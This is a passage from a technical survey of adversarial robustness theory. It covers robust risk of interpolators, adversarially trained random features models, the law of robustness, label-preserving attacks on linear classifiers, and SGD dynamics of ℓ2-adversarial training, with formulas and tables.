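The effect also depends on what the new coordinates contain. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which each of d features carries a weak copy of the output. The best predictor gives each feature a weight of 1/√d, and its standard risk falls like 1/d. The weight vector has ℓ2 norm 1 for every d, so an ℓ2 attack of fixed budget does no more damage as features are added. Its ℓ1 norm is √d, so the damage from an ℓ∞ attack of fixed budget grows like d.

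A random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer, so the number of trained parameters can change while the data stay the same. A model with more parameters than samples can usually fit the training data exactly, and this alone can do harm, even in linear models.

### Interpolation without label noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noiseless outputs y = ⟨x,θ₀⟩, where θ₀ has length 1. The attacker may only move inputs at right angles to θ₀, which leaves the true output unchanged. Training uses ridge regression on clean inputs and lets the penalty go to zero, which gives the minimum-norm interpolator.

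Let R be the standard risk and P the squared length of the part of θ perpendicular to θ₀. Then

robust risk = R + 2√(2/π)·ε_test·√(P·R) + ε_test²·P

The part perpendicular to θ₀ causes errors on clean inputs and also makes the model more vulnerable to attack. A ridge penalty shrinks this part, but it also shrinks the useful part along θ₀. Without noise, a penalty of zero minimizes the standard risk, but a positive penalty reduces the adversarial risk when the attack is strong enough.

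Their formula gives these values at ε_test = 0.4, the budget they use in their plots. Always predicting zero has a risk of 1.

| d/n | Standard risk, interpolator | Robust risk, interpolator | Robust risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

When d/n is at least 4, the interpolator does worse under attack than a predictor that ignores the input. Most of the remedy is to shrink the interpolator. At d/n = 2, multiplying it by 0.75 gives a robust risk of 0.73, lower than any ridge penalty achieves.

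Donhauser and colleagues leave ℓ2-adversarial training out of this comparison because they argue that it prevents interpolation. This is true only of the training loss under attack, which cannot reach zero. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the ordinary residuals do reach zero when the attack budget is small.

In classification, where the data can be robustly separable, Donhauser and colleagues do train adversarially. They use ℓ∞ attacks, true weights with a single nonzero entry and, in one experiment, eight times as many dimensions as samples. Once the classifier fits all the attacked training data, further weakening the ridge penalty or running gradient descent for longer raises both the standard and the robust error. Training attacks with a budget of 0.1 push about 8% of inputs across the true boundary, which acts like label noise. The effect does not depend on this noise, since both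 errors also rise when the training attacks cannot cross the boundary.

They conjecture that the penalty helps by making the weights sparser. A strong penalty keeps the weights short, so training balances the average margin against the ℓ1 norm. With a weak penalty, training leads to the robust maximum-margin classifier, which has to fit each sample individually and so spreads its weights over more coordinates. Flipping some of the training labels improved the robustness of the unpenalized classifier, because the data were then no longer separable, but a tuned penalty still did better. Against ℓ2 attacks, where sparsity does not matter, the penalty brought almost no benefit.

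### The random features model

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derive the exact robust risk of an adversarially trained random features model. The data again come from Gaussian regression, with ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1 and noise variance σ². The model is

f(x) = Σₗ θₗ·(max(⟨wₗ,x⟩, 0) − 0.40)

where w₁, …, w_N are random vectors of length 1. The function max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and subtracting 0.40 gives every feature a mean of zero. Training minimizes the squared loss under ℓ2 attacks with budget ε, and the test attacker has the same budget. N, n and d go to infinity together at fixed ratios.

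The derivation has four steps. The first is to find the worst perturbation. A ReLU is linear except at zero, and an attack moves most of the N inner products ⟨wₗ,x⟩ very little. With N = d = 10,000, the typical change is at most 0.02ε. Few units switch on or off, so the model is almost linear within the attacker's reach, and the worst residual is

|y − f(x)| + ε·‖Σ θₗwₗ‖₂, where the sum runs over the units active at x.

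This formula's error is of order log(d)/d^(1/6) for all weight vectors that are not too long and have no very large entries. Hassani and Javanmard prove that the trained weights satisfy both conditions.

The second step deals with the fact that different inputs activate different units, so the attack strength varies from sample to sample. They show that its square is within 1/log d of its mean for all but a vanishing fraction of the training samples. This has to hold for all candidate weights at once, since the trained weights depend on the samples. Two different units are both active about a quarter of the time, and a single unit half the time. For large d, the mean squared strength therefore simplifies to

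A² = ‖b‖₂² + 0.25‖θ‖₂², with b = ½Σₗ θₗwₗ

The vector b contains the model's effective linear weights, and ‖θ‖₂ is the length of the N trained weights.

### Gaussian equivalence under attack

The features are still nonlinear functions of x, while the convex Gaussian min-max theorem needs Gaussian ones. The third step replaces each feature by

½⟨wₗ,x⟩ + 0.30·uₗ

where uₗ is independent standard normal noise. The first term is the linear part of the ReLU. The noise stands in for the nonlinear part, which is uncorrelated with ⟨wₗ,x⟩ and has the same variance as the noise.

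A central limit theorem for weakly dependent variables shows that the replacement leaves the risk of a given weight vector unchanged in the limit. Training is harder to analyze because the trained weights could differ between the original and replacement features. Hassani and Javanmard first prove that the minimum training loss is the same for both, even when small multiples of ‖θ‖₂² and ‖b − θ₀‖₂² are added to the loss. The derivative of this minimum with respect to either coefficient equals the corresponding squared norm at the trained weights, so these norms must agree too. Earlier proofs for ordinary training assumed a smooth, odd activation function, which excludes ReLU.

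This equivalence can fail when the numbers of samples and features grow like d², a setting that *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies for random features.

The standard risk of the equivalent model is

M² = σ² + ‖b − θ₀‖₂² + 0.09‖θ‖₂²

and its robust risk is M² + 2√(2/π)·ε·A·M + ε²A². This has the same form as in linear regression, but the nonlinear part of the features adds both error and attack strength. It adds nothing useful, because the true function is linear.

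In the last step, as for linear regression, the min-max theorem reduces training to a problem in five scalars, which contains two one-dimensional searches. The random first layer enters this problem only through the limiting eigenvalue distribution of its Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products of the wₗ. The formula also gives the error that remains with unlimited data. The best random features model leaves about 45% of the signal's variance unexplained with one feature per dimension, 14% with three, and 4% with ten.

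### What the curves show

Hassani and Javanmard plot the robust risk against N/n at several noise levels, with three samples per dimension (n/d = 3). Simulations with only 100 dimensions and 300 samples match the theory closely.

Without an attack, the curve shows double descent, with its peak at N/n = 1 and its lowest value at very large N/n. Under attack, very large models stop being the best:

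- Without label noise and for budgets up to 0.5, the robust risk is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 and then rises. With σ² = 0.5, the same happens for budgets up to 0.05.
- For budgets of 1 or more, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, but it always stays above 1 + σ², the risk of predicting zero.

As in linear regression, the peak moves to larger models as the budget grows. More data favors small models even further. At ε = 0.1 with 100 or 1,000 samples per dimension, one plot shows the robust risk rising with N/n over its entire range. This makes sense because with 100 samples per dimension, even N = n/10 provides ten features per dimension, which already capture 96% of the signal.

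### Why very large models fail without a penalty

The equivalent Gaussian model explains the rise at large N/n. Suppose the weights fit every training output using only the nonlinear part of the features, with b = 0. When N is much larger than n, the training loss has many free directions to work with, and short weights are enough:

‖θ‖₂² ≈ 11·(1 + σ²)·n/N

The attacked training loss of this solution is about 2.75·ε²·(1 + σ²)·n/N, which goes to zero as N/n grows. The trained model's loss is at most this and at least ε²A², so A also goes to zero, as do b and ‖θ‖₂. In the limit, the model fits the training data, resists attacks, and predicts zero on every new input.

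This happens for any fixed positive budget. The robust risk approaches 1 + σ² from above because the remaining slope adds a term of order √(n/N), while the remaining signal removes only a term of order n/N. With σ² = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and N/n = 100, the robust risk is about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero.

Ordinary training avoids this collapse because it returns the interpolating weights with the smallest ‖θ‖₂. Representing the linear part through many features adds very little to ‖θ‖₂, so b stays substantial. Adversarial training instead minimizes A, and b enters A at full weight.

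### Does tuning remove the harm?

Hassani and Javanmard include a small penalty on the weights for technical reasons and let it go to zero at the end. They never tune it, so their curves describe large models with no explicit regularization. A large enough penalty would make every model predict zero, so a model with a tuned penalty can't do worse than predicting zero.

When N/n is very large, ridge regression on the random features, trained on clean inputs, gives the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs. If the loss is the mean squared residual and n/d = 3, the penalty of this equivalent linear model can take any value above about 0.12. The nonlinear part of the features keeps it from going lower. The table compares the limits of the robust risk as N/n goes to infinity.

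| Noise variance σ² | Budget ε | Adversarial training, no penalty | Ridge, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Tuning therefore removes most of the harm at weak and moderate budgets. With σ² = 0.5, the penalty that minimizes standard risk is 0.17. This is within the available range, so an infinitely wide model can be as accurate as any estimator. At ε = 1 with this much noise, three samples per dimension are too few for any estimator to beat predicting zero.

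Changing the training budget cannot replace a penalty here, because every positive budget leads to the same collapse. These limits do not determine the shape of the tuned curve at intermediate N/n, and they assume a linear true function. Larger models might have a real advantage if the true function were nonlinear, but at this scaling random features can learn only its linear part.

### The law of robustness

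A well-known theorem seems to point the other way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy data smoothly requires many parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit change in the input. If a model with p parameters has a mean squared training error below the noise variance by a fixed amount, then, up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

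√(nd/p)

A constant of order 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas n are usually enough to fit the data at all.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its mean by much more than L/√d. Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 have this property. For its training error to fall below the noise level, a function has to correlate with the random errors in the outputs. A fixed function that barely varies across inputs does so with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them can correlate with the errors only if p is at least about nd/L².

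Bubeck and Sellke apply this to ImageNet, a data set of 14 million images, though they stress that doing so involves a good deal of speculation. They estimate that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded inputs. They also show that no interpolating model of any size can be smooth if n grows faster than exponentially in d. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers dependent samples, among other cases.

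### Why the two results are compatible

Bubeck and Sellke assume that the model fits the noise and ask how smooth it can then be. Hassani and Javanmard let training determine how closely the model fits the data, and they measure performance on new inputs. The model with the true weights θ₀ has only d parameters and is as smooth as the true function, but its training error stays at the noise level, so the law does not apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

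The large random features model satisfies the law but still predicts badly. In the scaling used here, where every input coordinate has variance 1, the law's bound becomes √(n/p), and the attack strength A of the interpolating solution shrinks at exactly this rate, √(n/N). The interpolator becomes smoother with more parameters, as the law would suggest, but it does so by failing to capture the signal.

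The same is true of the construction Bubeck and Sellke use to show that nd parameters suffice. It places a bump of height yᵢ and radius 1 around each training input. In high dimensions a new input almost surely lies outside all the bumps, so the model predicts zero.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simple inequality. If a model with Lipschitz constant L fits the training data exactly, its attacked training loss is at most (Lε)². Its robust risk on new data is at least the noise variance σ², so the gap between the two is at least σ² − L²ε². This lower bound grows as the interpolator gets smoother, which makes a low attacked training loss poor evidence of robustness.

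### The cost of fitting noise in low dimensions

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask how robust an interpolator produced by any method can be. They keep the dimension fixed, let n grow and assume only that the true function is smooth to some degree. Without an attack, some interpolators are as good as the best estimators in this setting, in that their error shrinks as fast. These interpolators follow a good estimate except in tiny neighborhoods of the training inputs, where they jump to the training outputs.

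An attacker can exploit the jumps by moving a new input onto a nearby training input, where the model reproduces that sample's noise. The extra risk is the expected square of the largest noise value within reach. About nε^d training inputs lie within reach, up to a constant, which gives three cases for exact interpolation:

- If nε^d is small, the extra risk is proportional to it.
- Once nε^d is of order 1, the risk no longer goes to zero as n grows.
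- If nε^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nε^d), and predicting zero is eventually better.

More data therefore makes an interpolator less robust to a fixed attack. This loss of robustness disappears if the model may miss each training output by up to a constant times √(log n), about the size of the largest noise value. For attacks that reach at least one training input on average, a tolerance of this order is also nearly necessary.

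In Peng and Yang's simulations with one input variable and an attack of size 0.1, raising n from 80 to 300 lowered the adversarial loss of a standard local polynomial fit from 0.19 to 0.12. For an interpolator that is optimal without an attack, the same increase in n raised the adversarial loss from 1.23 to 2.25. They then trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its error without an attack rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while its adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04.

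They conclude that interpolating networks cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. The result covers only networks that fit noisy outputs almost exactly, since the extra risk vanishes without noise. The mechanism also weakens in high dimensions, as Peng and Yang point out, because the data are more spread out. In the proportional limit, two inputs are typically √(2d) apart, so an ℓ2 attack of constant size never reaches a training input. The harm that Donhauser and colleagues found in this limit comes from the slope of the fitted function, so it can occur without noise.

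Peng and Yang distinguish the adversarially trained models of Hassani and Javanmard from their own theory on the grounds that those models do not interpolate. This is true for small models or large budgets, but the calculation above shows that when N is much larger than n, adversarial training also drives the training residuals to zero.

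## Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

When a noise-free hidden linear rule with weights θ₀ sets the labels, a classifier that uses θ₀ labels every perturbed input correctly but still has a robust error of 38.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This is because robust error compares predictions with the labels from before the attack, which are wrong for inputs that the attacker has pushed across the true boundary.

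The problem also arises in models that are not linear. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares two definitions of a successful attack. Under the first, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction. Under the second, it succeeds if the model's prediction differs from the perturbed input's true label. The two definitions agree if the model classifies the original input correctly and all nearby inputs have the same true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires by definition that an adversarial perturbation leave the true label unchanged, so the true labelling rule has no adversarial perturbations.

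Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, count an attack only if it changes the model's prediction but not that of a reference classifier, such as human vision. If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, minimizing standard risk plus any multiple of this adversarial risk still gives a most accurate classifier, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. For the version of the risk that ignores label changes, their result also requires that no input lie within ε of a point where the best label changes. Gaussian inputs violate this condition.

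These theorems assume unlimited data and place no limit on the form of the classifier. With a finite sample, the trained weights differ from the true ones, and an attacker can exploit the difference without changing the true label. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) calculate how much damage these consistent attacks do.

### Only the misaligned part of the weights matters

An attack is consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the true score ⟨x,θ₀⟩ unchanged. The perturbation δ must therefore satisfy ⟨δ,θ₀⟩ = 0, so the attacker moves the input parallel to the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues restrict their attacker in the same way for regression.

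Split the trained weights into a part along θ₀ and a part θ_⊥ at right angles to it. The first part contributes nothing to ⟨δ,θ⟩, so an ℓ2 attacker can change this inner product by at most ε‖θ_⊥‖₂. With true weights of unit mean square, the part along θ₀ is mθ₀, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θ_⊥‖₂²/d = q − m²

where m is the alignment and q the squared length, as before. An unrestricted attack shifts the model's output by ε√q and a consistent attack by ε√(q − m²). With noise-free labels, the correlation between the model's output and the true score is c = m/√q, so the normalized attack size falls from ε to

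ε·√(1 − c²)

For other norms, subtracting any multiple κθ₀ from θ leaves ⟨δ,θ⟩ unchanged because δ is orthogonal to θ₀. The largest ⟨δ,θ⟩ the attacker can achieve is therefore ε times the smallest dual norm of θ − κθ₀ over all κ. After ℓ2-adversarial training with a ridge penalty, the trained weights θ behave like mθ₀ plus independent Gaussian noise. If θ₀ is also Gaussian, the best κ is m, and √(q − m²) replaces √q for every ℓp attack.

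### Two new error measures

The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies before or after the worst consistent attack. The consistent boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly before the attack but misclassifies after it. As with the ordinary measures, the consistent robust error is the standard error plus the consistent boundary error.

The formulas for the hidden linear rule still apply, with the smaller attack size. A consistent attack with budget ε does exactly as much damage as an unrestricted one with budget ε√(1 − c²). The table compares the two kinds of attack for ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5 and noise-free labels.

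| Correlation c | Standard error | Boundary error, ordinary | Boundary error, consistent | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 18.4% | 54.6% | 51.7% |
| 0.75 | 23.0% | 23.3% | 14.9% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 28.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 33.8% | 3.4% | 38.3% | 7.9% |
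| 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |

The ordinary boundary error rises as the model improves, because it increasingly counts attacks that change the true label. The consistent boundary error rises only slightly, to 19.5% near c = 0.2, and then falls to zero. For accurate classifiers, a consistent attack of this size multiplies the standard error by about 1.75.

Classifiers with nearly the same ordinary robust error can also differ widely in consistent robust error. With ten samples per dimension, the maximum-margin classifier and the one that averages yx over the training samples have ordinary robust errors of 38.3% and 39.5%, but consistent robust errors of about 9% and 21%.

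The true weights have no consistent error under any attack norm, so the tradeoff that ℓ∞ attacks create with unlimited data disappears. This agrees with the theorem of Suggala and colleagues.

Vulnerability also depends on how the inputs' variance is spread across directions. Vilucchio and colleagues consider inputs whose variance falls as a power law from one direction to the next, with the true weights along the direction of largest variance. For the same c, which here measures the angle between the two weight vectors, a classifier is more vulnerable if θ_⊥ lies in low-variance directions, because θ_⊥ then adds little to the model's typical output but an attacker can still use it to change the output just as much. The effect can be modest. With 1,024 dimensions, variances proportional to 1/i, c = 0.5 and ε = 1, a consistent attack exists for 12% of inputs if θ_⊥ is spread over the low-variance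 directions, and for 9% if it lies in the ten directions just below the largest.

### Why some vulnerability remains at any finite sample ratio

Consistent attacks become impossible only when the trained weights are exactly parallel to the true ones. Vilucchio and colleagues divide the misalignment into two parts. One is the difference between the trained classifier and the best possible estimator, which better tuning can reduce. The other is the misalignment of the best estimator itself, which remains at every finite α unless the true weights are sparse or discrete. The best estimator's standard and consistent errors both fall in proportion to 1/α but never reach zero.

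Training directly against consistent attacks would require knowing which perturbations leave the score unchanged, and Donhauser and colleagues point out that this amounts to knowing the direction of θ₀. In noiseless regression, such training recovers the true weights. Adversarial training in these models therefore uses unrestricted perturbations, and protects against consistent attacks only to the extent that it improves the alignment.

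### A model with more features than hidden variables

To study overparametrization, Vilucchio and colleagues separate what determines the label from what the learner observes. Each input has d hidden variables z, and the label is the sign of ⟨z,θ₀⟩. The learner sees p features

x = Fz + u

where F is a fixed matrix and u is Gaussian noise, and fits a linear classifier with p weights. In the proportional limit, models of this kind behave like random features models, so p plays the role of the network's width.

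In the paper's main example, F copies the d hidden variables into the first d features and leaves the other p − d features as pure noise. If p is smaller than d, F copies only p of the hidden variables. The hidden variables have variance 1/d and the noise has variance 1/p, so adding features makes each copy more precise.

The attacker perturbs z rather than x and must keep ⟨z,θ₀⟩ fixed. The attacker cannot exploit weights on the pure-noise features, but these weights do add to the spread of the model's output. A large model can therefore become less vulnerable either by aligning better with θ₀ or by placing much of its weight on features the attacker cannot reach.

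They then tune the training budget and a ridge penalty for each error measure and plot the results. All three robust measures fall as the number of samples grows, and no single model size is best for every amount of data. As p/n grows over the plotted range, the consistent robust error falls, and it falls faster when there are more samples per hidden variable. The ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stay roughly constant or rise slightly. According to the abstract of the 2025 preprint, larger models become more vulnerable to label-preserving perturbations, but this is true only of the boundary error.

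The two consistent measures can move in opposite directions. The classifier that averages yx over the training samples is an example, and its errors have explicit formulas. The table uses two samples per hidden variable and a budget of 0.5, rescaled to hidden variables of unit variance.

| p/d | p/n | Standard error | Attack size divided by ε | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error |
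|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 35.5% | 0.55 | 11.5% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 31.9% | 0.58 | 12.3% | 44.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 25.9% | 0.64 | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| infinite | infinite | 23.1% | 0.66 | 14.9% | 38.0% |

More features make the model more accurate, which lowers the consistent robust error and gives the attacker more correct predictions to overturn. They also remove feature noise from the model's output, so the attacker controls a larger share of what remains. For this untuned classifier, the ordinary robust error falls slightly, from 50% to 46%.

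### Do the trends reverse for extremely large models?

The paper's Proposition 4.11 predicts that, for the logistic loss, noise-free labels and ℓ2 attacks, the consistent robust error eventually rises towards Φ(ε) and the consistent boundary error falls towards Φ(ε) − 1/2 as p/n goes to infinity. At ε = 0.5 these limits are 69.1% and 19.1%, the same as for a classifier that guesses at random. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that such a reversal could help explain why experiments disagree about whether larger networks are more robust.

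In the proof, the trained model's alignment with the true weights vanishes like √(d/p), which does not fit the model as the paper defines it. As p grows, the noise in the d informative features disappears, and the pure-noise features of different samples become nearly orthogonal, which acts like an additional ridge penalty. Training then amounts to regularized classification on the hidden variables, and the correlation c tends to a positive number. For the averaging classifier with two samples per hidden variable, c rises from 0.44 at p = d to 0.75 in the limit, and neither trend reverses. The paper's equation for the alignment appears to lack a factor of √(p/d). The plotted curves agree with simulations over their finite range, so only the predicted reversal is in doubt.

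### Checks on a neural network and on images

Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the experiment with a two-layer ReLU network of 256 hidden units, both layers trained on clean data. They kept 1,000 hidden variables, raised the number of features from 1,000 to 16,000, and used two, three or four samples per hidden variable. The attacker followed the gradient for 50 steps from several starting points, removing any movement along θ₀ at each step. As p/n grew, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error rose, and the consistent robust error fell because the network became more accurate. The data still came from the Gaussian model, so this experiment tests the choice of classifier but not the assumptions about the data. It also stops at p/n = 8, so it does not show how extremely large models behave.

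A second experiment used images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST and of sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. Checking whether an attack is consistent requires the true score, which real images lack. The researchers therefore passed each image through 784 random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random projections, and trained a linear classifier on them. This classifier served as the true rule and supplied the labels. They then used ℓ∞-adversarial training to train a second model on noisy features built from the Fourier features.

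The consistent boundary error again rose with model size. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of samples, so the image results clearly support the first trend but only partly support the second. The "true" boundary here is a linear rule in random features, and an attack that does not cross it may not look harmless to a person.

### A fixed score is stricter than a fixed label

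If labels are random with a probability that depends on the score, keeping the score fixed is the natural condition, because any perturbation that changes the score also changes the label's probability. With noise-free labels, this condition excludes many perturbations that leave the label unchanged, since an input far inside the positive class can move some way towards the boundary and still be positive. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measures as lower bounds on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. As a next step, they suggest allowing small changes in the score.

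The bounds can be very loose. For ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5, the same two-dimensional geometry gives the robust error when the attacker must preserve only the label:

| Correlation c | Score fixed | Only the label fixed | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37.9% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| 0.95 | 17.5% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.9% | 29.0% | 38.3% |

As c approaches 1, the first error goes to zero, but the second approaches 25% and is zero only when the alignment is perfect. The model misclassifies inputs in a thin wedge between the true boundary and its own. An attacker who may change the score can push inputs into this wedge from up to ε away, however thin it is. If the score must stay fixed, only inputs that already lie almost on the true boundary can reach it. The result that consistent errors vanish with more data therefore depends on the stricter definition. With continuous true weights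 and noise-free labels, at least a quarter of inputs remain vulnerable to label-preserving errors at this budget, at every finite sample ratio.

The latent-variable model is also limited because its features are fixed in advance. Real networks learn their features from the data, and training could make them more or less sensitive to directions that do not affect the label.

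## The path of stochastic gradient descent

Most exact results on adversarial training, such as those of Javanmard and colleagues, describe the weights that minimize the training objective. If the minimizer is unique, it doesn't depend on the path an algorithm takes to reach it. In practice, engineers stop training after a limited number of steps and often keep the learning rate well above zero, so the final weights do depend on the path. Experiments on neural networks suggest that adversarial training is especially sensitive to the learning rate and the stopping time.

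*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) computes the whole path of streaming stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for ℓ2 attacks. Streaming SGD updates the weights after each sample and never uses a sample twice. The theory covers a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss, and inputs drawn from one or two Gaussians. The most detailed results are for least squares with a single Gaussian.

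### One fresh sample per step

We take inputs with covariance Σ and true weights θ₀ of bounded length, and do not divide the risks by d. Write r = y − ⟨x,θ⟩ for the residual on a new sample and N = ‖θ‖₂ for the length of the current weights. The attacked loss is (|r| + εN)²/2, where the factor ½ only simplifies the gradient. One step of SGD with learning rate η is

θ ← θ + (η/d)·(|r| + εN)·(sign(r)·x − ε·θ/N)

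The term with x fits the sample, and the term with θ/N shrinks the weights. The step size must scale as 1/d because a typical input has a squared length of order d. A noticeable change in the weights therefore takes a number of steps proportional to d. Sabelli measures time as t = (number of steps)/d. This is also the number of samples used so far per dimension, so t plays the same role as the sample ratio α.

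### Equations for the risk

The weights move randomly, but in high dimensions their risk and length follow almost deterministic curves. If the inputs are independent with unit variance, two numbers are enough to describe the state: the alignment m = ⟨θ,θ₀⟩ and the squared length N². They follow

- dm/dt = −η_eff·[(1 + λ_eff)·m − ‖θ₀‖₂²]
- dN²/dt = −2η_eff·[(1 + λ_eff)·N² − m] + η²·(robust risk)

where η_eff and λ_eff depend on the current state in a way derived below. The last term is the effect of randomness. A single step adds about (η²/d)·(|r| + εN)² to the squared length, and d such steps per unit of time add η² times the average of (|r| + εN)², which is the robust risk.

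With correlated inputs, each direction in which the inputs vary needs its own pair of equations, for a total of 2d equations. Sabelli proves that the risk along the actual path stays close to the equations' solution over any fixed time, with an error that shrinks as a power of d. The proof requires that the weights never reach zero, where the attacked loss has a kink, so it does not cover training that starts from zero.

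A stochastic differential equation, which adds continuous random noise to an ordinary one, describes the weights themselves:

dθ = −(gradient of half the robust risk)·η dt + η·√((robust risk)·Σ/d) dB

Here B is a d-dimensional Brownian motion. In high dimensions, the solution's risk and length follow the same curves as those of the SGD weights, although its individual entries do not. Gu, Guo and Li (2021) had derived a similar equation for general losses in *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent*. Their approximation requires the learning rate to go to zero. Sabelli's instead requires the dimension to go to infinity, so it also holds for large learning rates.

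### Where the adaptive penalty comes from

Let R be the standard risk, including any label noise, and c = √(2/π). By the closed-form loss, half the robust risk is

R/2 + cεN√R + ε²N²/2

The gradient of R/2 is Σ(θ − θ₀), that of √R is Σ(θ − θ₀)/√R, and that of N is θ/N. Applying the product rule to the middle term and collecting the results gives

(1 + cεq)·Σ(θ − θ₀) + (ε² + cε/q)·θ, with q = N/√R

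(This q is unrelated to the squared length in the classification sections.) The first part is the gradient of ordinary least squares times a number, and the second is the gradient of a ridge penalty. On average, the weights therefore move as if SGD were solving ridge regression with

- learning rate η_eff = η·(1 + cεq)
- penalty λ_eff = (ε² + cε/q)/(1 + cεq)

The penalty and the learning rate multiplier both change during training, and they depend only on q, the ratio of the weights' length to the root of the risk. With ε = 0.5, the penalty is 4.1 at q = 0.1, 0.46 at q = 1 and 0.06 at q = 10, while the learning rate is multiplied by 1.04, 1.4 and 5.0 at the same values of q. Early in training, the weights are short and the risk is large, so q is small and the penalty is strong. As the model fits better, q grows, the penalty weakens and the steps become larger.

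When θ is close to zero, λ_eff·θ has a length of about cε√R, regardless of the length of θ. The attack therefore pulls the weights towards zero with a fixed force, like a penalty on ‖θ‖₂ rather than on ‖θ‖₂². If the budget is large enough for this force to exceed the pull of the signal, ‖Σθ₀‖₂, then predicting zero is the most robust choice.

The equivalence with ridge regression is approximate because the noise terms differ. Ordinary SGD with learning rate η_eff has a noise term proportional to R + 2cεN√R + (2/π)·ε²N². In adversarial training the factor 2/π becomes 1, so it is slightly noisier. Sabelli proves that over a fixed time the two methods' risks differ by at most ε² times a constant independent of d, but the difference does not vanish in infinite dimensions.

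A related decomposition helps with a fixed data set. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, train regression models by solving a series of ridge problems. The method rests on the identity

(|r| + εN)² = min over 0 < s < 1 of r²/s + ε²N²/(1 − s)

With s fixed for each sample, the best weights solve a weighted ridge regression, which has an explicit solution. For given weights, the best s is |r|/(|r| + εN), and the algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating s. At this value of s, the average ridge penalty is ε² + ε·(mean |r|)/N, which is the finite-sample version of the numerator of λ_eff. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the method to find patterns that involve few variables. Its implementation adds a small constant to the denominators to avoid division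 by zero when residuals vanish.

### Why a constant learning rate stops short

In ordinary least squares without label noise, every residual is zero at the true weights, so the random part of the updates shrinks to zero as SGD approaches them. Any constant learning rate below 2d/Tr(Σ) therefore steadily reduces the expected distance to the true weights. For independent inputs of unit variance, this bound is 2.

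Under attack, the residuals never vanish, because |r| + εN is at least εN. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest robust risk and G the gradient of half the robust risk. The squared distance from θ* changes at the rate

−2η·⟨G, θ − θ*⟩ + η²·(Tr(Σ)/d)·(robust risk)

The first term goes to zero as SGD approaches θ*, but the second does not. For any constant learning rate, however small, SGD moves away from θ* on average within some region around it. Sabelli concludes that no constant rate guarantees steady progress. Label noise has the same effect in ordinary least squares.

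The weights then keep fluctuating, but their risk and length can still settle down. Sabelli shows that if q converges, its limit solves a single scalar equation. Without label noise and with independent inputs of unit variance, this equation is

q² = (1 − h)/λ_eff² + h, where h = η·(1 + 2cεq + ε²q²) / (2·(1 + cεq)·(1 + λ_eff))

Sabelli proves that q stays between two positive bounds but assumes, without proof, that it converges. It did converge in simulations with 800 dimensions. The solution is unique under a mild condition, which holds here for budgets up to about 109.

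The table solves the equation for true weights of length 1. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.

| Learning rate η | Penalty, ε = 0.5 | Standard risk | Robust risk | Penalty, ε = 1 | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
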